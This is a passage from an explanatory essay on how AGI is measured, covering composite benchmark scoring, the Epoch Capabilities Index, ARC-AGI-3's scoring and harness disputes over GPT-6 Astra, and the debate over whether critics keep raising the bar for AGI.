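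They also explain that the problem can be hard to notice because developers make up for the missing memory by giving a model a huge amount of text to read at once, such as all the code for a program. They expect this expensive workaround to fail when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience. It works for short jobs, so a benchmark made up of short tasks would not reveal the weakness.

Other kinds of average are less forgiving. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalises low scores even more heavily. With nine domains at 100%, the results are:

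| Score in the tenth domain | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and proposes averaging over a whole family of such rules. For domain scores s₁ to s₁₀, each rule has the form

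M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

M(p) is the ordinary average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati's measure is the average value of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1. It gives scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, based on an earlier set of domain scores in which GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%.

Fourati's measure is very sensitive to scores near zero. To keep the formula from breaking down, Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million, and so reports GPT-5's geometric mean as 16% when it is really zero. With the final domain scores, the measure gives GPT-5 about 23%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% in memory storage instead of zero, the measure would give about 36%, although the ordinary average would rise by only a tenth of a point. Testers probably could not reliably distinguish 1% from zero.

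Fourati notes that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure something different from the 24% and 58% figures, and an easier or harder set of puzzles would have given different scores.

The system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets about 38% on Fourati's measure, so it ranks below a system that scores 40% in everything. Someone who needs an assistant for a project lasting months might agree with that ranking, but someone with a single hard question would not. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) calls the question of whether high scores in some domains can make up for low scores in others "compensability", and argues that the answer depends on what people will use the score for. He separates this from commensurability, which is whether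 a five-point gain means the same amount of improvement in every domain; scoring every domain out of ten does not ensure that it does.

GPT-5's score depends more on the averaging rule than on the weights. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower its ordinary average from 57% to 52%, and leaving out speed would raise it to 60%, but switching to the geometric mean would reduce the score to zero.

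### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 avoids the problem by not computing a total score. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a large sample of adults, then report the percentage of people that a system outperforms in each faculty.

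A system above the human median in all ten faculties would be likely to do well in many settings, while one below it in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. Few people are above the median in all ten themselves. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. People's abilities are correlated, so the real figure is higher, but it is probably still well under half. Burnell and colleagues don't say at what point a system becomes an AGI. They say that even a system at the 99th percentile in everything would need further scrutiny, because no sample of people captures the full range of human ability.

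Both lists of ten draw on research into human cognition, but they differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Only the DeepMind list treats metacognition and attention as separate faculties, and only the Hendrycks list treats mathematics as a separate domain. Psychology evidently doesn't yield a single list, so a system's result will depend partly on which one the testers use.

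The framework is a plan, and the only profiles published with it are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues thought existing benchmarks were inadequate for carrying it out, and Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Learning is the ability that Chollet considers central to intelligence.

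### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a composite score for comparing AI systems with one another, not with people. Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI owns the index.

The index is meant to compare models that are too far apart for any single benchmark. An old model scores zero on a hard test and a new one scores 100% on an easy test. Suppose model A took only an easy test, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both. B's two results show how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to estimate how far C is ahead of A. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. Their formula for the score that a model should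 get on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below should score 12%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

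The formula also shows why the index has no threshold for AGI. Only the difference between C and D matters, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and so is the size of a unit. In the paper, zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, the set of Winograd-style sentences. The public index uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A model that scored 200 would be two and a half times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but even that comparison depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a gain of 15 points need not be the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale.

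Some evidence suggests that the index predicts a measure outside the benchmarks it is built from. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' "time horizons", which measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index's capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The ten-domain definition lacks this kind of outside check.

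Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses "Claudiness" to mean what remains in the scores after removing the main dimension, general capability.

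### What a general factor is

A single number can summarise dozens of benchmarks fairly well because models that do well on one usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained it. Principal component analysis, a common way to look for such a factor, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. With five unrelated tests, this sum accounts for 20% of the variation. It accounts for 60% if every pair of the five tests has a correlation of 0.5, and 100% if all the correlations are perfect. For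 people, the figure is typically between 40% and 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Finding a general factor does not explain why scores are correlated. Spearman thought the cause was something like mental energy. Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests shared some of them. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary, which is well established, from *g* as a single capacity in the mind, which is still disputed.

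With AI models there is a further complication. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated, because older children are taller and know more words. Release dates have a similar effect on benchmark scores, since, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer tried to remove this effect in a study of five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics:

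| Models compared | Number of models | Variation captured by the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, after adjusting for release date | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

A strong general factor remains after the adjustment. It may reflect differences between companies more than the nature of machine minds, because a company with more computing power, better data and more staff can improve its model at everything at once. Krakauer also notes that models learn from much the same text and that developers work to raise scores on known benchmarks.

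The "fall" in his title is the drop from 92% to 77%, which he attributes to developers starting to specialise. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, he found 64% for models released after September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models. The 92% and 77% figures come from only seven models each, so chance may explain part of the drop. Saturation may also explain part of it. The average score rose from 59% in the earlier group to 80% in the later one, and as models approach the maximum score, the differences between them shrink and chance affects their ranking more.

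A rise or fall in the general factor, the single component that best accounts for models' performance across tasks, is not much evidence about whether AGI is near. Krakauer suggests that this factor should account for more of models' performance as they approach AGI. This seems mistaken, because correlations depend on differences between models and not on how good the models are. If every model did everything perfectly, there would be no differences to correlate and so no general factor. A test that every model fails completely also has no effect on the result. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, so comparing them would not reveal that this ability was missing.

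### Whether a human model fits machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and there is little evidence that they vary in the same way among machines. In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They found a strong general factor, but Reynolds notes that the four narrower factors beneath it had no clear interpretation. Ilić and Gignac thought the results showed achievement rather than intelligence. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have faculties that people lack.

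An experiment that Reynolds describes illustrates the risk. Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires on social attitudes and moral values that psychologists had designed for people. The answers were correlated as human psychology predicts. For example, models that scored high on sexism also tended to score high on racism. But the questionnaires did not predict which models would behave worse in matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the models with worse questionnaire scores tended to behave better. A test can therefore reproduce the human pattern of correlations and still fail to predict what a machine will do.

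More generally, Reynolds argues that two well-supported conclusions do not always combine to support a third. In his invented example, one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in a research tool's drafts. These findings do not show that the reviewed drafts are reliable, because neither study measured how often the tool overlooks an important case. If it did so in 20% of drafts, a fifth of the final documents would be seriously defective.

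An argument from a composite score to AGI also moves from answers on particular tasks to abilities such as reasoning or memory, and then to work that nobody tested. Each step needs its own evidence. Adding domains broadens the first step but does not support the second. A high score in law, mathematics and programming could reflect general ability, or only an ability to answer short, self-contained questions of familiar kinds.

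CHC theory is still useful as a checklist. Anyone who defines AGI by comparison with an educated adult needs a list of what educated adults can do, and the theory provides one that AI developers did not write. It made models' lack of long-term memory obvious at a time when they were doing well on most popular benchmarks. Using the theory to infer that a machine has abilities nobody has tested is much harder to defend.

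### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An average can also hide changes within a single test. If a model gets better at half of the questions and equally worse at the other half, its average stays the same. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The average score typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by almost seven.

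In November 2026 Google researchers released a benchmark that measures this kind of inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to be consistently right across the variants and on repeated tries.

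On a single try, the best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When the researchers required consistency, those models' scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols.

Some drop was inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent mistakes will give four right answers in a row only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The observed 86% is close to this, which suggests that the models' mistakes are scattered rather than confined to a few kinds of question they can never answer. People who make occasional careless mistakes would also lose points under this rule, so a fair human baseline would have to apply it.

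Scattered mistakes still matter for definitions of AGI that require a system to work autonomously. If a job has 50 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and nobody corrects the mistakes, the job will fail almost four times in five.

The exam's ranking does not favour its makers, since the top model is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The choice of questions is a more serious limitation, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions on which a leading model's failure would be surprising. The 86% therefore shows that the best models of late 2026 still made elementary mistakes, but it does not estimate how reliable they were on easy questions in general.

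## 2026: ARC-AGI-3, two scores for one model and the claim of an "AGI era"

### Games without instructions

Google's exam consists of questions that people already know how to answer. In ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC benchmark, the test-taker must learn an unfamiliar video game by playing it. ARC Prize launched the benchmark on 25 March 2026, at an event where Chollet and Sam Altman discussed how to measure intelligence. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), designers made each game by hand, and players receive no instructions, rules or stated goals.

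In an invented example, the player sees a coloured grid and has four arrow keys. The keys move a blue square, but nothing explains the yellow tiles, the red door or the small shape in the corner. By moving around, the player discovers that stepping on a yellow tile rotates the small shape, and that the door opens only when the shape matches a mark on it. After completing this level, the player moves on to one with two doors.

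The earlier ARC puzzles came with demonstrations, so the solver had all the evidence from the start, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to collect it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out what counts as winning, and planning how to win.

To see whether people could do this, ARC Prize had 458 members of the public play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and had one attempt at each game, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that proved too hard, and at least two people finished each of the 135 that remained.

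As with ARC-AGI-2, "Humans score 100%" in the launch announcement meant only that. Individual players did much worse. ARC Prize has published recordings of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 12 who tried sp80 did.

ARC Prize also says that people and machines received identical information, which is not quite right because people watched a screen while models receive each frame as text. People could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and whether the models could do so became the main dispute about the benchmark.

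### Counting moves

A system's score depends on how many moves it makes as well as on how far it gets. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level that a system completes:

level score = (baseline moves / system's moves)²

The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the first-time players who completed it. If the number of these players is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values.

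Suppose the third level of the door game has a baseline of 20 moves. A system that needs 25 moves scores (20/25)² = 64%. One that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. A system that finds a shortcut and needs only 16 would score 156%, but the rules cap the score for each level at 115%.

Later levels count for more, with the first having a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on. Suppose the door game has five levels. The system matches the baseline on the first two, takes 25 moves on the third, needs twice the baseline on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

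(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 64% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) / 15 ≈ 39%

although it completed four of the five levels. Even if it had matched the baseline on all four, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%. The final result is the average over all the games.

Chollet has said that the scoring rule should discount brute force and reward progress beyond the easy opening levels. The score counts only moves that affect the game, so a system loses no points for reasoning at length, or for writing a program that imitates the game and trying thousands of moves in it. Still, this score fits Chollet's definition of intelligence better than a percentage of puzzles solved, because the number of moves is a rough measure of how much experience a player needs. It leaves out what a system had already learned in training, which his definition also takes into account.

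The baseline describes a good player more than a typical one, because people who got stuck on a level have no effect on it. Only two people finished the last level of sp80, so the slower of them set its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recordings that the average tester would score 48%. momom2, a forum user who put the human average between 40% and 80%, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for machines "basically p-hacking" (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result).

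That charge seems too harsh, since ARC Prize published its scoring rule and the recordings that let others check it. A gap between about 50% and less than 1% would still have been striking. But the slogan could mislead later readers, because a machine that scores 60% has probably done better than the average person who took the test.

In April ARC Prize made the scoring rule slightly easier. Until then, the second-best player's result had set the baseline for each level, so one lucky run could determine it. Each level's score had also been capped at 100%, so fast play on other levels could not make up for a slow one. ARC Prize reported that the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

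### The July argument about memory

For three months the leading models scored close to zero. In July they began to improve quickly:

| Date | Model | Score with the official harness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |

The March score was the best of the four that The Decoder reported at the launch. ARC Prize's own launch announcement gave 0.26% for "frontier AI". The May score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and Karten's *Continual Harness* (2026) gives the June score as the best verified result at the time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

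OpenAI's researchers wondered why their model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could hardly play these small puzzle games when it had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. In an explanation published on 29 July, OpenAI said the official harness kept making the model forget.

Sol reasons privately before each move, and the harness deleted this reasoning after the move. In the door game, the model might work out on its tenth move that yellow tiles turn the shape. On its eleventh, it could see that it had stepped on a yellow tile, along with any brief note it had written, but not its earlier reasoning or plan. It had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early moves.

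OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. One carries the model's reasoning over from one move to the next. The other, compaction, replaces an overlong conversation with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

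OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is good because it used the same model on the same games. Others can also repeat it, since the games are public. The result does not show that Sol was better than Anthropic's Opus 5, though The Decoder's first report said that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from hidden ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, so the public games seem easier.

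Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder quotes him as saying that it is fair to use general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that any customer can turn on. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, making comparisons harder, but thought this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

Others changed the harness much more, without retraining Opus 5. In August researchers at Nvidia wrapped the model in software that managed its memory and supervised its work, and its score rose from 30% to 100%, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, later reported that the same model completed every level and scored 99.95%.

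These results would be less impressive if the teams used the public games, because anyone can play those repeatedly and adjust a harness until it works. ARC Prize had already shown in its paper on the benchmark how uneven the gains can be. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, which was similar to games the harness's makers had worked with. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

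### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, ARC Prize tested it on the hidden games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" does what OpenAI had asked for in July, preserving the model's reasoning between moves and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize repeated the test with the model set to different amounts of reasoning:

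| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned, but with the adapter it hardly did. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. A model without its earlier reasoning likely benefits from more thinking because it has to reconstruct the rules of the game from its notes at every turn, which a model that remembers the rules doesn't need to do.

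This would also explain why costs fell as effort rose. A model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves, so it makes fewer requests. The adapter was cheaper than the standard harness at every setting in the table. In the runs where Astra finished a game with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and took less than a third of the time.

OpenAI's higher score with the adapter therefore did not come from more computing. Even if the test had included all 110 of the benchmark's non-public games, the 99.9% run would still have cost about $170 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $14 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus. But Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

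ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played, and found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. This, along with the low number of moves, is some evidence that Astra was working out how the games functioned rather than stumbling through them. It does not show how much Astra's performance depended on practice with similar games during training.

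The most widely repeated comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first score comes from the adapter and the second from the standard harness, so part of the apparent improvement came from a change in the test. Constantin admits that The Next Web, which published her article, had made this comparison in its launch coverage. Other writers were more careful. Willison gave both of Astra's scores and their costs, and Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, put the lower score first.

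Like-for-like comparisons still show a very large improvement. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The squared formula makes these figures hard to interpret, but a system that finished every level at a steady pace would score 7.8% if it took about 3.6 times as many moves as the baseline, and 62.7% if it took about 1.3 times as many. With reasoning preserved, the nearest comparison is between Sol's 38.3% on the public games and Astra's 99.9% on the hidden ones, which are probably harder. Sol had much the same memory settings in OpenAI's July test and scored far below 99.9%, so a good part of Astra's score came from the model, and the title of Constantin's article goes too far in the other direction.

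### Which harness is fair

The argument for the standard harness is that it treats every model alike. If each company uses its own software, a difference between two scores may come from the software, and outsiders can't tell how much. ARC Prize kept its harness plain, without tools or special features, to make models' weaknesses easier to see. Chollet's old argument about chess programs also applies. An engineer who writes a harness that tests one hypothesis at a time and keeps a list of confirmed rules has done some of the thinking that the games are supposed to require. On this view, a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

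OpenAI replies that no test measures a model by itself, because every harness, even one that looks neutral, involves choices about memory and prompting. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and customers use them that way. It therefore argues that a test that deletes this reasoning measures how well a model performs under a restriction it will seldom face in practice.

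The human baseline also supports allowing the adapter. The people in San Francisco remembered their own thoughts throughout each game, and they would surely have needed more moves if they had been made to start afresh after every move with only a page of notes. If the score is supposed to compare a machine's learning with a person's, the machine should be allowed to remember too. momom2 compared the refusal to allow a harness with forbidding models to reason step by step on the first ARC puzzles. That comparison seems about right for memory, but not for software designed around these particular games.

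Chollet's distinction handles this fairly well. It allows for keeping a model's reasoning, which is a general feature that OpenAI developed for other purposes, but not for the Duke harness, which its makers designed around a few of the public games. Some cases in between will be awkward. A general harness can become specialised through small adjustments, none of which looks like cheating, and outsiders cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

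The adapter score is probably the better measure of whether a system can learn these games as efficiently as people do. The standard score is more useful for comparing different companies' models when they have the same limited memory. ARC Prize decided to publish both from then on, with labels. That is more sensible than declaring either to be the true score, though a company can still quote only the higher one.

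### "I do think we're there"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra's release the beginning of "the AGI era". He said people might eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further, saying "AGI has arrived". OpenAI sells the model, and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on.

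Constantin writes that OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9% score. Many readers may have understood it that way, but neither man had named a test, as AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, noted. This makes their statements hard to refute. If Brockman had said that Astra was AGI because it had mastered ARC-AGI-3, critics could have pointed to the 62.7% score or to the narrowness of the games. Constantin also writes that OpenAI revised five of its launch metrics within days.

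ARC Prize, whose test had produced the most striking number, called Astra's results a major milestone and real progress towards generalisation, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It also pointed out that the games are limited because their rules never change or involve chance and each has a definite goal, whereas most problems outside a game have neither fixed rules nor a clear end.

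These are reasonable points, and ARC Prize had made the main one in advance. Its tone was different in the spring, however, when it published the human recordings with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The two positions are consistent, because failing such a test is stronger evidence against AGI than passing it is for AGI. But anyone who read only the spring announcement could reasonably have thought that a machine that closed the gap would qualify. Astra learned these games as efficiently as people, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires this for any skill that a person can acquire, and whether Astra can do that is still an open question.

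In a report of 10 September, AGI Society noted that no test for AGI is generally accepted and tried to judge the claim by comparing Astra's published results with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The older ones include Turing's game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Others would require a machine to take a university degree, make coffee in a stranger's house or hold down ordinary jobs. The list also includes Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage.

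There was little evidence of how Astra would do on most of the earlier tests in this history. AGI Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace test, and nobody had tried Astra on several of the other abilities. The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of tasks at a command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra's near-perfect play in unfamiliar games therefore did not come with near-perfect scores on practical computer work, which matters when judging Brockman's claim by any economic definition of AGI. A skilled person might not score 100% on these tests either, so the percentages do not show how far Astra was from human ability.

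The comparison mainly shows what nobody had checked. It cannot rule out that Astra was AGI, because most of the gaps are tests nobody had run, not tests Astra had failed. But a claim that AGI has arrived needs evidence from a wide range of abilities, and in September 2026 there was no such evidence from several of the proposed tests.

### The scores in December

By the end of the year three companies had models that could finish almost every game. Faisal, reporting on ARC Prize's December contest, also describes how the leading commercial models did under each harness:

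| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results page, which does not name the harness. That score is so far above the model's standard one that it almost certainly involved an adapter. The same page lists 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model.

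Which company is ahead now depends on the harness. OpenAI leads with the adapter, and Anthropic leads by almost 11 points without it. The adapter scores are now too close to separate these models, so the benchmark is saturated in that form, but the standard scores are still far apart. Gemini loses nearly 48 points when it has to rely on its own notes and Fable only about 16, which suggests that Fable is much better at writing down what it will need later. This skill is useful but narrower than the learning ability that ARC-AGI-3 was designed to measure.

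Cheaper models are far behind. On ARC Prize's page, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. Six months earlier, a system with about 80% on ARC-AGI-2 would have looked close to human at learning new rules. Evidently a model can do well on those puzzles and still be unable to find out for itself what a simple game is about.

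Results from the ARC-AGI-3 competition, which excludes commercial models, also show what a harness can contribute. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, though nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics processor and a nine-hour limit. The agents tested their ideas about a game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. No one trained the model on the test games. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's best paper prize with a related idea, in which the model keeps a complete record of its observations and actions and searches it with code.

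The contest used different games from the commercial tests, so Frieder's score is not directly comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. But in March the best models scored under 1%, and nine months later a modest open model achieved Frieder's score on one processor. Much of that improvement seems to come from good record-keeping, which makes the games look less like a test of raw intelligence than they did at first, although people who solve hard problems also keep good records.

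ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. In September it said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. By December it was describing the target as the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not only known ones. According to Faisal, ARC Prize argues that AI has shown it can work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has stated them formally. It cited as examples OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

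Such a test will be harder to score than a game. Each level of ARC-AGI-3 has a defined goal and the moves are counted, so a computer can score it and anyone can check the result. If a task calls for a new idea, nobody can list the right answers in advance, and a judge would have to decide whether an idea was really new. A human baseline may be even harder to establish, because ARC Prize has always justified its tests by showing that ordinary people can pass them, and it is unclear how many people would invent something in a 90-minute session.

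## Whether it is a fault to change the test after machines pass it

ARC Prize is planning a fourth benchmark because machines have almost finished the third. Some people regard this as ordinary measurement, and others as another case of sceptics raising the standard after machines reach it. Sceptics, in turn, say developers keep loosening the definition of AGI until existing products meet it.

### The charge against sceptics

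In 2023 Shane Legg of Google DeepMind wrote on social media that AGI was probably not far off. He defined AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can usually do. He added that some people now wanted to "set the AGI bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", and that this only showed how much progress there had been.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* made the charge more broadly in late 2025. A friend of the writer had suggested that people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, perhaps superhuman. Yet when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, the result barely made the news. The thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because people in 1995 would not have had time to discover what the systems do badly.

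The fullest version appeared in the journal Nature in February 2026. Two philosophers, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, a linguist, Leon Bergen, and a machine-learning researcher, Mikhail Belkin, argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) They started from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they used:

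- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two, and that few people ever reach the third. On this view, critics who demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries are asking for superintelligence. Chen and colleagues also objected to a double standard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that we credit other people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence", without looking inside their heads.

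They seem to be right about some of these demands. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published two weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, Blaise Agüera y Arcas says many people who talk about AGI now mean superintelligence. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "AGI", calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

### Replies to the Nature comment

*Nature* printed several replies. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is a longer version of one. They accept that a general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks, but deny that doing well is enough to show general intelligence. They also argue that similar answers can come from very different processes. In one experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their verdicts often matched, but when the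 evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

This kind of reply is useful because others can test for the weakness it describes. Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption could keep that figure low however capable the machines are. They also say that the meaning of AGI stayed broadly stable for many years until people began to weaken it, but Aguilera Briones points out that the literature has long contained dozens of non-equivalent definitions.

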